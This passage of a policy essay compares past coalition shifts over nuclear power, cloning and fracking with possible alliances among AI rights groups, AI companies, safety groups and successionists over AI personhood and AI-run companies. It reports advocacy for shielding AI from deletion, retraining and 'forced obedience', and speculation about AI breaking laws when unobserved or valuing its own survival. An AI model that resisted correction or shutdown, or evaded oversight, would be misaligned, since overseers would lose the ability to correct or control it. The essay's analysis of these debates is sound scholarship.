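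The two groups disagreed about new reactors for about five years and about Diablo Canyon for ten. Eissler had wanted the club to oppose nuclear power in 1966. It eventually did so because of evidence about cooling systems and earthquakes, without first accepting his wider objections to the technology. In coalition theory, this is roughly an example of learning, helped by a shock. The theory's stability hypothesis, that allies in a major controversy stay together for about a decade, does not fit the club well. Brower and Siri had worked together for years but became opponents within months of the first vote.

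### Climate change and the second dispute over Diablo Canyon

Siri argued for reactors on conservationist grounds. High Country News' *Nuclear energy the divide over Diablo* quotes him calling nuclear power "one of the chief long-term hopes for conservation", because one large plant on the coast could keep coal plants and dams out of wild places. Concern about climate change later gave environmentalists a stronger version of this argument, since reactors emit very little carbon.

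It did not persuade Diablo Canyon's old opponents at first. In 2016 Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Environment California negotiated an agreement under which PG&E would close the plant by 2025, and the legislature endorsed it almost unanimously in 2018. In 2022, when California faced possible electricity shortages, Governor Gavin Newsom, a former opponent of nuclear power, pressed the legislature to keep the plant open, according to Nuclear News' *California lawmakers see the light, vote to extend Diablo Canyon operation* (2022). The American Nuclear Society counted scientists, labour unions, environmentalists and the Clean Air Task Force among the supporters of an extension.

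On 1 September 2022, the legislature approved up to five more years of operation for Diablo Canyon and a state loan of $1.4 billion to PG&E (California Air Resources Board, *Senate Bill 846 (Dodd, Bill), Diablo Canyon Powerplant*, 2022). The vote was again nearly unanimous, but in the opposite direction. Mothers for Peace, a local group that had fought the plant in court in the 1980s, says Newsom threatened to veto legislators' climate bills if they refused. If that is true, the vote is a poor measure of how many of them had changed their minds about reactors.

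Friends of the Earth, the Sierra Club's California branch and the Union of Concerned Scientists all opposed the extension. The Union had supplied the technical case against reactors in the early 1970s, and its *Last-Minute Bill to Extend Operation of California's Diablo Nuclear Plant is Misguided* (2022) warned that the plant needed earthquake upgrades. Climate change led other environmentalists to support the plant but did not change the position of the organisations that had opposed it for decades.

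### The alliance against human cloning

After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Congress considered banning two kinds of human cloning. Reproductive cloning would produce a baby genetically identical to an existing person, and almost nobody in Congress defended it. Research cloning would produce an embryo that scientists would destroy by taking its stem cells. Conservatives wanted to ban both kinds, while most Democrats wanted to ban only reproductive cloning.

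At first the sides were familiar. Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* reports that in 1998 the biotechnology industry and medical researchers lobbied for the narrow ban, anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives lobbied for the wide one, and no other group was visibly involved. Supporters of abortion rights hesitated to criticise research cloning because they feared that doing so would raise the moral status of embryos. The wide ban failed in the Senate when only 42 members, all anti-abortion Republicans, voted to end debate. The industry officially supported the narrow ban but made no effort to pass it after the wide one failed.

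In 2001, Representative Dave Weldon, a Republican opponent of abortion, proposed a ban on both kinds of cloning, with penalties of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing, 2001). Judy Norsigian, a women's health activist, and Stuart Newman, a biologist who supported abortion rights, testified for the ban. In *Ban Human Cloning Right Now* (Norsigian and Newman, 2001), they acknowledged that they were on the same side as conservatives who opposed abortion.

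Feminists and abortion opponents could both support the bill without changing their views of the embryo. Abate (2001), in *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate*, explains that the feminists feared a trade in women's eggs and wombs, while the abortion opponents had religious objections. Both groups feared that cloning would lead to designer babies.

Many feminists still refused to join the campaign against cloning. According to National Journal, Norsigian recruited the biologist Ruth Hubbard and the writers Barbara Seaman and Naomi Klein, but the columnist Katha Pollitt called the idea that cloning was a serious threat "nutty". Rosemary Dempsey of the Center for Reproductive Law and Policy, an abortion rights group, said it was too early for her organisation to take a position on reproductive cloning.

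The House of Representatives passed Weldon's bill on 31 July 2001 by 265 votes to 162. Fox News' *Biotechnology debates reveal political fault lines* reported that a rival bill allowing research cloning failed by 178 to 249, and that the socialist Bernie Sanders voted with the conservative Republican leaders Tom DeLay and Dick Armey. Few other members voted so unexpectedly. The Center for Genetics and Society counts 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents in favour. Most of the Democrats came from conservative or blue-collar districts, and only 12 were liberals. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* used a looser test and found 21 supporters whose voting records were at least 75% in favour of abortion rights. Even if all 21 had voted against the bill, it would have passed by 244 to 183.

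The alliance outside Congress kept growing over the winter. In early 2002, 67 prominent progressives signed a statement on cloning that The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics* treated as a sign of left and right converging. Biologists, public health advocates and supporters of abortion rights also wrote to Senate leaders, calling for a permanent ban on cloning babies and an indefinite halt to research cloning (*Coalition urges ban all human cloning*). The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* objected that a halt with no stated end was hard to distinguish from the conservatives' ban. One signatory, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, had admitted that the position was arguably closer to that of most conservative Republicans.

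Scientists, biotechnology companies and patient advocates opposed them. At a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Human Cloning*, one speaker compared cloning to organ transplants, saying that people worry about the sale of organs but few of them want to ban transplants. The Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research also submitted a statement. Their side also attracted unexpected supporters, including Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator who opposed abortion but was willing to allow research cloning.

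By March 2002, both bills were a few votes short in the Senate. In June, Sam Brownback, the Republican sponsor of the wide ban, and Mary Landrieu, a Democrat who supported abortion rights, tested support for a temporary moratorium, but the Senate never voted. The House passed the wide ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, and the Senate again did not take it up. No federal ban on either kind of cloning became law.

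The joint campaign is well documented only from July 2001 to the summer of 2002, though its participants may have kept in touch for longer. The activists' alliance had little visible effect in the House, where support for the ban was 62% in 2001 and 61% in 2003.

### Embryos and AI as legal persons

The moral status of embryos has since become directly relevant to AI. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed early exclusion bills, which deny legal personhood to AI. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, points out that both states already treated embryos as human beings in their homicide laws. Idaho's definition of murder includes killing a human embryo, but a bill to give embryos full legal personhood there has only been proposed.

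Kalantry read the legislative debates and questioned two of the laws' supporters. Senator Tammy Nichols of Idaho wrote that natural rights come from human dignity and "the Creator—not algorithms". Representative Brooks of Utah expected AI to develop human-like features eventually but thought this would not make it a person. Brooks did regard "pre-birth entities" as persons. Kalantry concludes that these legislators use genetics as their test for personhood, so an embryo qualifies because it belongs to the human species and an AI system cannot qualify, whatever its abilities.

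Kalantry calls the test incoherent because both states also recognise corporations, which have no genes, as legal persons. Both laws preserve corporate personhood. Legislators could answer that a corporation is a legal device people use for their own purposes, and that their test concerns only who has rights by nature. Kalantry also suggests that anyone who gives embryos rights because they could become people should also give rights to AI that may come to resemble us. That objection works against an argument based on potential, but Nichols and Brooks based theirs on species.

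Kalantry prefers a theory by the law professor Jessica Berg, who separates natural persons (human and born alive) from juridical persons. Something can become a juridical person if it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if its personhood would benefit society. Corporations qualify for the second reason. An embryo can't suffer, and in Berg's view its personhood would bring society no benefit, so it doesn't qualify. Kalantry thinks current AI also meets neither condition, partly because people injured by an AI system might have to sue the system, which might own little, instead of its developer. But the theory would allow AI to qualify if it came to have feelings.

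Someone who goes by species would protect an embryo but not a future AI system that can suffer, while someone who goes by sentience might do the opposite. AI personhood could therefore divide people along the same line as abortion. So far this is only a possibility, since opponents of AI personhood also include people like Kalantry, who reject the legislators' reasoning but agree with the result, much like the feminists who supported Weldon's bill. If exclusion bills used the language of the abortion dispute, some of these opponents might withhold their support, as supporters of abortion rights did over cloning in 1998.

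### Fracking and the coalitions that held

Companies frack by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. Tanya Heikkila and Christopher Weible, political scientists at the University of Colorado Denver, surveyed officials, campaigners, company staff, academics and others who regularly tried to influence fracking policy in New York, Texas and Colorado.

State of the Planet's *The Politics of Fracking* (2014) summarizes the researchers' results for New York, where the state had paused permits. They divided respondents into supporters and opponents of fracking, who disagreed about almost everything they were asked. Opponents thought the pause had helped the environment without harming the economy, while supporters thought the reverse. Since first getting involved, opponents had become more convinced that the health and environmental risks were serious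 and supporters had become less convinced, although both groups had lived through the same years of research and argument.

A study that starts by sorting people into two groups will not find a third, and people's memories of their earlier views are unreliable. Repeated surveys are better evidence. Olofsson, Heikkila and Weible (2017) contacted 551 people involved in the Colorado dispute for *A Summary Report of a 2017 Survey of the Politics of Oil* and received 186 replies. They had run similar surveys in 2013 and 2015.

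Of the 157 people who gave a position in 2017, 41% wanted to stop or limit fracking, 27% wanted it to continue at the current rate, and 32% wanted more of it. Olofsson and colleagues found many similarities to the two earlier surveys and judged that positions on whether to limit or expand fracking were generally set. Nearly all respondents (96%) thought the issue was at least as contentious as others in Colorado. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the threat from their opponents at 3.5 for the state and 2.8 for themselves. Yet they described relations with their opponents as somewhat collegial, and on nearly every regulatory question they most often wanted the state government to be in charge.

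They also said that convincing proof that fracking was safe, or that it was dangerous, would do more to change their minds than the wishes of most Coloradans. Heikkila and Weible were less hopeful about New York, where they thought the dispute was about values and more technical science would not necessarily reduce it. Both findings can be right, because people who sincerely promise to accept convincing evidence still decide for themselves what convinces them.

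The Colorado surveys show that the overall balance of opinion was stable, but they are weaker evidence that individuals kept their positions. The totals would look the same if ten people had switched sides in each direction between 2015 and 2017. About 27% of respondents had become less convinced of fracking's benefits, but some of them may have been opponents from the start. Of the 186 respondents, 77 were local officials and 14 came from environmental groups, so the large group in the middle may partly reflect officials' caution.

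In 2019 the Colorado legislature passed a law that made protecting health and the environment the first duty of the state's oil and gas regulator. *How anger and fear influence policy narratives* analysed 474 testimonies from the committee hearings and still found two coalitions. The winning coalition expressed anger at the industry, while the losing one relied more on fear of what the bill might do. The law changed the policy, but there was no sign of a new alliance.

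### Comparing the three disputes

| Dispute | Main disagreement | Votes that forced a choice | Party leaders | Change in alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Safety, growth and which places to protect | Sierra Club votes in 1967 and 1969; California law in 2022 | No party line inside the club; a Democratic governor pushed the 2022 law | A lasting new organisation, though the two groups' policies converged; some environmentalists later backed Diablo Canyon |
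| Cloning | The embryo's status for conservatives; the use of women's bodies for feminists | House votes in 2001 and 2003; none in the Senate on the later bills | Republican leaders backed the wide ban, Democratic leaders the narrow one | About a year of joint campaigning; few liberal votes |
| Fracking | Health, environmental and economic effects | Colorado law in 2019 | Not covered by the surveys | Little visible change |

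Only the cloning dispute was about moral status, and only for some participants. The feminists could join because the bill did not require them to agree that embryos have moral status. The deepest split was in the Sierra Club, where nobody was arguing about the moral status of anything new. Brower came to see nuclear power as a moral issue because of its danger to people and the planet. On this evidence, an alliance can split without a dispute over moral status, and where an older dispute has already divided people on that question, raising it may keep them in their existing coalitions.

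The Sierra Club referendum made the quarrel worse, and Siri later said it had become "almost impossible psychologically" for people to change position. Few members crossed over in the House vote, where doing so meant that a supporter of abortion rights had to side with the anti-abortion movement on a cloning bill that included prison terms. The Senate did not vote, so the activists avoided a harder decision about whether to ban research cloning permanently, as the conservatives wanted, or only halt it indefinitely, as many progressives had asked.

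Party leaders probably did more than anything else to limit how far the cloning debate crossed party lines. About 90% of House Republicans supported the wide ban, compared with 30% of Democrats. Sierra Club members had no party leaders to follow in 1967, and few people could have predicted from their earlier loyalties how they would divide. Unusual alliances over AI personhood should therefore be easier to form before the parties adopt opposing positions on it. However, three disputes are too few to separate the effect of parties from that of abortion, which had divided Americans for decades before the cloning debate.

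### Why famous realignments mislead

The cloning alliance is easy to find because journalists liked to write about how unusual it was. The San Francisco Chronicle wrote of an "odd-couple pairing", USA Today of an "odd mix of activists", and the Washington Post, in *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows* (Weiss, 2002), of environmentalists standing "shoulder to shoulder" with religious conservatives. The alliance received this attention although it brought perhaps only 12 to 21 unexpected votes in the House. Newspapers are less likely to report that coalitions have stayed the same, so those cases are harder to find.

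Historians tend to write more about disputes that realigned coalitions, which distorts any estimate of how often realignment happens. If 10 of 100 technology disputes produce a realignment, and historians write about all 10 of those but only 10 of the other 90, half of the recorded disputes will include a realignment, although the true rate is one in ten. Adding fracking to the comparison doesn't correct the error, because it was chosen as a dispute in which coalitions changed little. A fairer sample would start with a list of technology bills drawn up before anyone knew which would attract unlikely allies.

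Opponents of abortion knew what they thought about embryos long before 2001, but most people have had no comparable reason to decide what they think about the standing of machines. Beliefs on such new subjects are still fluid, as Garic notes in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (2025), so people may change sides more easily over AI than they did in these older disputes.

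## What would AI rights groups and AI companies gain or lose by allying?

An AI rights group and an AI company have a reason to work together when both want to defeat the same measure. Both could oppose powers to shut a system down, orders to delete or retrain a model, intrusive monitoring, and limits on what AI systems may say. Safety groups want governments to have most of these powers, but limits on chatbots' speech matter more to the safety groups' allies in child safety and consumer protection.

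| Measure | What a company gains by defeating it | What a rights group gains by defeating it | Where their interests part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory shutdown | Keeps its product on sale | The system keeps running | The company still wants to switch off models that no longer pay |
| Orders to delete or retrain a model | Avoids losing or repeating expensive training | The system keeps its memory and character | The company deletes and retrains models itself |
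| Intrusive monitoring | Saves money and protects trade secrets | The system gains something like privacy | The company monitors its own models and would continue to |
| Limits on AI speech | Faces fewer lawsuits and can sell more kinds of conversation | The system can talk about itself freely | The company's training shapes what the model says |

### Shutdown, deletion and monitoring

Rights groups and accelerationists sometimes use similar language. The Sentient Intelligence & Artificial Intelligence Freedom Alliance (SIAIFA), a small rights group, calls terminating a potentially conscious system "an act of violence". Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto that impeding AI development "is a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. But Andreessen meant the deaths of people whom AI might have saved, not the termination of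 AI systems. No company appears to have told a court or legislature that shutting down an AI system would wrong the system itself.

SIAIFA is closer to the accelerationists than other rights groups are because, like them, it opposes state control of AI and restrictions on how far a system may develop. Yet it blames AI's creators for those restrictions, and it wants to abolish the "forced servitude" of conscious systems, which it regards as slavery. A company could quote SIAIFA's objections to state control, but abolishing that servitude would put the company out of business if its systems counted as conscious.

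Companies delete models far more often than regulators do, so rights groups direct their complaints at companies. UFAIR named "Big Tech" in the headline of its 2025 warning about deletion. *Legal Analysis* (2026), a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, argues that deleting a companion model violates the dignity of the person who depends on it, and proposes extending the right to life to AI. If a regulator ordered a company to delete a model, UFAIR and the company could both object, but UFAIR would also want to stop the company from deleting the model itself.

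Retraining divides them further, because UFAIR already accuses companies of censoring their models. Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* quotes the group's chatbot co-founder as saying that UFAIR's main goal is to protect such systems from "deletion, denial and forced obedience". That goal conflicts with the companies' business, because obedience is much of what their customers pay for.

The idea that monitoring might violate an AI system's rights comes from Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge. She asked in a Yale Law Journal Forum essay whether a sentient AI might have a right to be free from unreasonable searches and seizures. If courts recognized that right, government inspectors might need a warrant to examine a model's internal workings. A company could welcome that, because the Constitution restrains governments and would leave the company free to examine the model whenever it liked.

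So far this is only an idea in a law journal. Florida's attorney general proposed in September 2026 that companies whose chatbots take part in crimes should face heavy fines, pay victims and have outside monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. A company can object to such a monitor on ordinary grounds, such as cost and confidentiality, without claiming that a chatbot has privacy.

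### Speech claims in court

Companies have come closest to claiming rights for AI when defending lawsuits over what their chatbots said. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her teenage son killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech entitles people to hear speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) quotes a bolder line from the company's brief, that the amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers".

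The company relied on its users' right to hear, so it didn't need the court to recognise a chatbot as having rights. Its example of a non-human speaker was a corporation. Ehrett, a lawyer who opposes AI personhood, thinks the defence could be read as claiming that the chatbot's words are the company's own protected speech. He considers this perhaps the most direct route to AI personhood in practice, but the legal person in that case would still be the company.

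Garcia's lawyers were the ones who brought up the chatbot's mind. According to ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for state legislators, they argued that the chatbot could not claim free speech because it lacked intent and consciousness, and cited a case in which a court held that a talking cat named Blackie had no speech rights. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes Garcia's objection that the company wanted to extend speech protection beyond "expressions of human volition".

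In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit proceed. She rejected the speech argument, at least for the time being, because she was not ready to decide that the chatbot's output was speech (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*). But she allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, so a commentary from the think tank AEI treats the case as one about the right to receive speech. The parties later settled, which left the question open.

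OpenAI faces a similar dispute over a mass shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she is asking the court to reject a First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) says both companies claimed speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker". The column rejects the claim, citing a 2021 paper that compared language models to parrots and said their output carries no communicative intent.

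A rights group could help a company answer the argument about intent, because such a group believes that at least some chatbots mean what they say. But companies already have a defence that doesn't depend on this belief. In the Garcia case, EFF, a digital civil liberties group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief warning that treating a chatbot as "a thinking, speaking robot" hides the choices of the people who make and use it. They also warned that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Barthold (2026), writing for the free-market side in *AI and the First Amendment*, also prefers protecting AI output to letting the government choose it. If a rights group persuaded the court that the words belonged to the chatbot, the company would find it harder to present them as its own expression.

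Free speech is still the right a company could most safely concede, because the First Amendment limits only governments. A chatbot with full speech rights could not use them to resist its developer's training. UFAIR would gain a precedent that an AI system can hold a constitutional right, but it would not gain a remedy for the censorship it complains about. It would also face opponents such as Move to Amend (2026), which campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations and has already rejected such rights for AI "in the strongest possible terms".

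### Why each side might refuse

A company's main objection would be that AI rights restrict what it can do with the systems it owns. A system with property rights could keep its earnings, one with contract rights could turn down work, and one with the right to sue could take its developer to court. Salib and Goldstein propose these rights because they fear that without them, people and highly capable AI systems would each find it rational to disable or destroy the other, even if they suffered heavy losses in doing so. With these rights, both would have something to lose from a conflict.

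Ehrett describes a kind of personhood that would suit companies much better, in which developers could become the guardians of their AI systems because the systems cannot exist outside the hardware that runs them. Developers could then speak for the systems' legal interests and present regulators as a threat to "helpless" AI. Personhood might also make a company harder to sue by letting it blame the system for any harm. A rights group that wants AI systems to be independent should insist on a guardian other than the developer. A company that backs rights only when it would exercise them on the system's behalf is defending its own power.

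One company has already tried to blame its chatbot for wrong advice on fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a legal entity responsible for itself, and rejected the argument. Opponents of AI personhood want to rule out such defences. The Future of Life Institute has endorsed the principle that AI must not serve as a "liability shield" for those who deploy it, according to *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*.

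Welfare duties would also cost money. Storing a retired model's weights is fairly cheap, but keeping the model running would take computing power that the company could sell. A company can limit these costs while its measures are voluntary, but some people who take AI suffering seriously want to make them mandatory. One reader of Holly Elmore's essay *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience* replied that voluntary codes are as inadequate for sentient AI as they would be for protecting children from abuse. He wanted enforceable laws but opposed a moratorium, so a company could find him a useful ally against a pause, though the laws he wanted could later cost it money.

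Elmore reaches the opposite conclusion about a moratorium. She directs PauseAI US, which wants to halt advanced AI development, and gives possible AI suffering as a top personal reason for a pause. She argues that evolution gives us grounds to infer what hurts an animal, but that nothing similar connects a language model's words to whatever it might feel, so a model could be suffering even if its output described it as content. She rarely raises this reason in her public campaigning, which focuses on risks to people, so a company looking for allies among those who worry about AI could easily overlook it.

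Many members of the public would be both concerned about sentient AI and cautious about it. In a 2024 survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public how much they agreed with statements about AI with subjective experience, on a scale from -2 to 2. The average was 1.43 for adopting safeguards now against the risks of such AI, and 0.76 for the idea that it would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI. These respondents were not rights campaigners, but a rights group that opposed all safeguards would have trouble recruiting among them.

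Some executives, most prominently Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, reject AI rights altogether. Others may fear ridicule. Futurism described UFAIR's human members as probably deluded, and a company that funded the group would invite the same coverage.

An alliance could also damage researchers' credibility. *Digital minds governance* (2026) reports interviews with 29 experts on how society should treat AI systems that might be conscious. Interviewees generally preferred quiet institution-building to loud campaigning. They said many groups opposed to AI already dismiss concern for digital minds as industry hype. They also warned that companies could use public belief in AI consciousness to manipulate people. Funding from AI companies would make both suspicions more plausible.

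Matthew Barnett supports both AI rights and the AI industry. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and has argued for giving capable AI agents legal freedoms. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that he expects AI systems with their own goals to seek legal rights within society rather than overthrow governments by force. His views on AI risk make him less inclined to support heavy regulation.

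Salib and Goldstein, who work within the safety field, favour similar rights. The main question is whether rights could replace oversight or would require it. A system that can own property has less reason to steal, but it may still gain by breaking the law whenever it expects not to be caught. If so, enforcing the law would still require inspectors, which weakens Barnett's case for lighter regulation.

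### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the subject under debate can change which side a rights group is closer to. Each organisation has a score on four questions, from -1 (strong opposition) to +1 (strong support).

| Question | Rights group | Company | Safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown powers | -0.5 | -1 | 1 |
| Limits on development | 0.5 | -1 | 1 |
| Legal standing for AI | 1 | 0 | -1 |
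| Developer liability | 0.5 | -1 | 1 |

The distance between two organisations on a question is the difference between their scores. The rights group and the company are 0.5 apart on shutdown, 1.5 on limits, 1 on standing and 1.5 on liability, an average of 1.125. The rights group and the safety group are 1.5, 0.5, 2 and 0.5 apart on the same questions, which also averages 1.125. If the four questions are weighted equally, the rights group is as close to the company as it is to the safety group.

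A legislature's agenda can change which potential ally is closer to the rights group, even if no one changes position. If the legislature spends its session on shutdown powers and legal standing, so that these questions count double, the rights group's average distance becomes 1.00 from the company and 1.33 from the safety group. If limits on development and liability count double instead, the distances are 1.25 and 0.92, so the safety group is closer.

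An AI rights group might agree more with companies on state legislation, in Ohio for example, and more with safety groups on federal legislation. The exclusion bills in state legislatures concern AI's legal standing, while the mandatory testing and approval that some observers expect from the next Congress would limit AI development.

A single-issue rights group would be less affected by the agenda. If it had no position on limits or liability, and so scored 0 on both, it would be nearer to the company under all three weightings. With equal weights, the distances would be 0.875 and 1.375. UFAIR made no demand on either subject in its 2025 release, so it is worth watching what it says about them.

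The company's neutrality on standing also matters. If it opposed standing as firmly as the safety group does (a score of -1), its distance from the original rights group would be 1.375 with equal weights. Even if shutdown and standing dominated the agenda, the result would only be a tie, at 1.33. Companies whose executives reject AI rights outright could therefore lose this ally, although agreement on policy is only one influence on who works together.

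### Licon's public choice argument

Public choice theory analyses voters, officials and lobbyists as people who respond to their own incentives. The philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon applied it to AI rights in *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights*, a June 2026 essay in Mises Wire, which is published by the libertarian Mises Institute. He concludes that democracies will handle the question of AI's moral status badly, whatever the correct answer is.

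Licon begins with the risk that people will treat an AI system that can suffer as mere property, or give legal protection and public money to one that only imitates feeling. People can't tell which mistake they are making because they judge from outward behaviour, which designers have an incentive to make as lifelike as possible.

Elections do little to correct mistaken views about AI consciousness, because a single vote almost never decides an election and so a voter's error has almost no effect on the voter. But a voter who disagrees with political allies may lose friends or standing. Licon expects people to adopt their own side's view and reward anyone who supplies a respectable argument for it. This favors extreme views, because holding a moderate view that follows the evidence does little to show a person's loyalty.

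The last part of the argument is that favourable rules on AI companions and AI labour would bring large gains to a few developers, advocacy groups and professional associations. The losses would be spread thinly across taxpayers and people or animals whose needs receive less attention as a result. Those who gain would therefore have more reason to organise and lobby than those who lose, most of whom would hardly notice.

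Licon considers a remedy from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wants developers to build only systems that clearly lack moral standing or clearly have it. Licon doubts that regulators could hold to this rule under pressure from these organised interests, and thinks the question of moral standing would return with more sophisticated systems anyway.

In an earlier article, Licon predicted that many voters would lobby to protect their relationships with AI, whether or not AI has moral standing. The users who campaigned to save GPT-4o fit that prediction on a small scale, but they organised against the developer. Developers and attached users share an interest only while the product remains on sale.

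The prediction about political loyalty has not come true yet. The experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* described AI welfare as an issue that few people notice and that neither the left nor the right especially favors or opposes. Licon could reply that loyalties will form once the issue matters more, but his essay gives no date or threshold for judging this.

Ohio's House Bill 469 tests the claim about lobbying more directly. The bill would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from personhood, owning property and managing companies, and hold humans or companies liable for harm the systems cause. If developers expected to profit from AI rights, they should have defended the possibility of such rights. TechNet, whose members include leading AI companies, did oppose the bill. But *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) says the group objected that the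 definition of AI could cover almost any rule-based software and that the liability provisions posed "an existential risk" to developers.

TechNet also said that product liability law already covered negligent design. Cory Scott, a cybersecurity specialist at Cleveland State University, told the same committee that product liability law generally doesn't cover software because software isn't a physical object. If Scott is right, defeating the bill would leave developers with less liability than TechNet suggested. That would be a concentrated gain of the kind Licon describes, but it doesn't depend on the moral status of AI.

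The advocacy groups in his account were absent in Ohio. The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* record covers three hearings and names TechNet as the only opponent, with no AI rights group on either side. Some people did object to the bill on grounds of consciousness. States Newsroom's *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future* complained that no future test could establish AI consciousness if the bill passed. Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* called state laws against AI personhood premature. All 27 experts asked about such bills in the interviews had concerns. These critics could have formed a coalition of convenience with TechNet, but there is no sign that anyone tried.

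The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* opposed the same bill to defend the rights of people and businesses, citing its effects on free expression, digital property, start-ups and automated contracts. This free-market group also set up the World Vapers' Alliance, which makes it a plausible broker between AI companies and users of AI companions.

Licon's theory also treats developers and advocates as beneficiaries of the same rules, but only some rules would benefit both, such as a ban on state restrictions on AI companions. A right for AIs to refuse deletion or keep their earnings would impose concentrated costs on the few companies that own advanced models, and by Licon's own reasoning, those companies would organise against it. Public choice theory therefore predicts that the industry would support cheap or symbolic AI rights and strongly oppose expensive ones.

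### Successionists as allies and liabilities

AI companies would have to concede less to ally with successionists than with rights groups. Someone who welcomes machines succeeding humanity need not ask a company to preserve old models, pay wages to AI agents or submit to a guardian. Successionists who oppose controls on AI, such as Guillaume Verdon, want much the same policies as accelerationist investors, at least for now.

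Some investors have openly sympathized with effective accelerationism ("e/acc"). Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that Andreessen called Verdon's pseudonymous account a "patron saint of techno-optimism". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the science investor Jim O'Neill among those who noticed the movement. Some admirers added "e/acc" to their online names. The New Atlantis also names AI safety as one of the movement's chief adversaries, so the two groups share an opponent.

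The drawback for accelerationists is embarrassment. Verdon wrote that his side was building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us", which an opponent could quote in a campaign advertisement. Clarke, who would choose the accelerationists over their critics every time, concedes in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* that enthusiasm for progress regardless of the consequences "strikes people as unhinged". A voter who wants AI to remain a tool may tolerate a company's complaint about paperwork, but would probably be alarmed to learn that the company's supporters expect AI to replace people.

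A contributor to the discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* disputes that effective accelerationists are indifferent to human survival. The contributor argues that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value, and that the movement trusts markets to keep AI beneficial. This answers the charge that accelerationists want a massacre, but not the objection to gradual replacement, which Verdon has said he can accept. If machines did most of the buying and selling, markets might offer little incentive to protect people.

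Accelerationists can reduce the embarrassment by promoting their policies without the philosophy. Leading the Future did this in 2026 with advertisements that praised candidates in terms that suited local voters. Verdon's ideas can also be presented in more familiar terms. Reason magazine asked him whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", which, by analogy with the constitutional right to bear arms, would be a right for people to have powerful AI. A company or a gun owner could support that right without any opinion on whether AI should succeed humanity.

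## Who backs companies run by AI, and why?

In 2026 the governments of Argentina and Delaware each proposed to let AI agents run companies. Politicians promoted these plans to compete for investment, and entrepreneurs promoted them because they wanted clearer rules and limited liability. Both groups made a commercial case, though an AI-run company could also own property and make contracts, which some AI rights supporters want AI systems to be able to do.

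### Milei's article and Harari's reply

President Javier Milei advertised Argentina's plan to technology firms in a Financial Times article on 4 June. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026), he offered the country as a haven where AI could develop freely. The plan would leave AI unregulated, create a new legal category of "non-human corporations", and offer a low corporate tax rate. Futurism quotes Milei defining these corporations as "entities operated by AI agents or robots", with or without human shareholders.

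Milei called limited liability "a precondition for their existence", according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*. Limited liability normally means that shareholders can lose their investment but don't owe the company's debts. It is less clear whom it would protect in a company without shareholders.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that governments must not grant AI agents legal personhood. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* summarizes the exchange. Harari's main concern was accountability. An AI system cannot go to prison for breaking the law, as an executive may, so it might take risks or exploit loopholes that would frighten a person. A country could end up with powerful organisations that have no human decision-maker to hold responsible.

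Milei compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, which helped make Amsterdam a financial centre. Harari answered that the company also burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial city the company built where Jayakarta had stood.

Milei said he was surprised because Harari had praised limited liability in his book *Sapiens*. He pointed out that nobody can jail an ordinary corporation either, so states fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. He argued that the same penalties could deter an AI agent if it "values its own survival, continuity, or resources". He expected advanced agents to be cautious because they could calculate the consequences of their actions precisely. He also thought AI-run businesses would appear with or without a law, and that regulators could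 control them more easily if they had a legal form.

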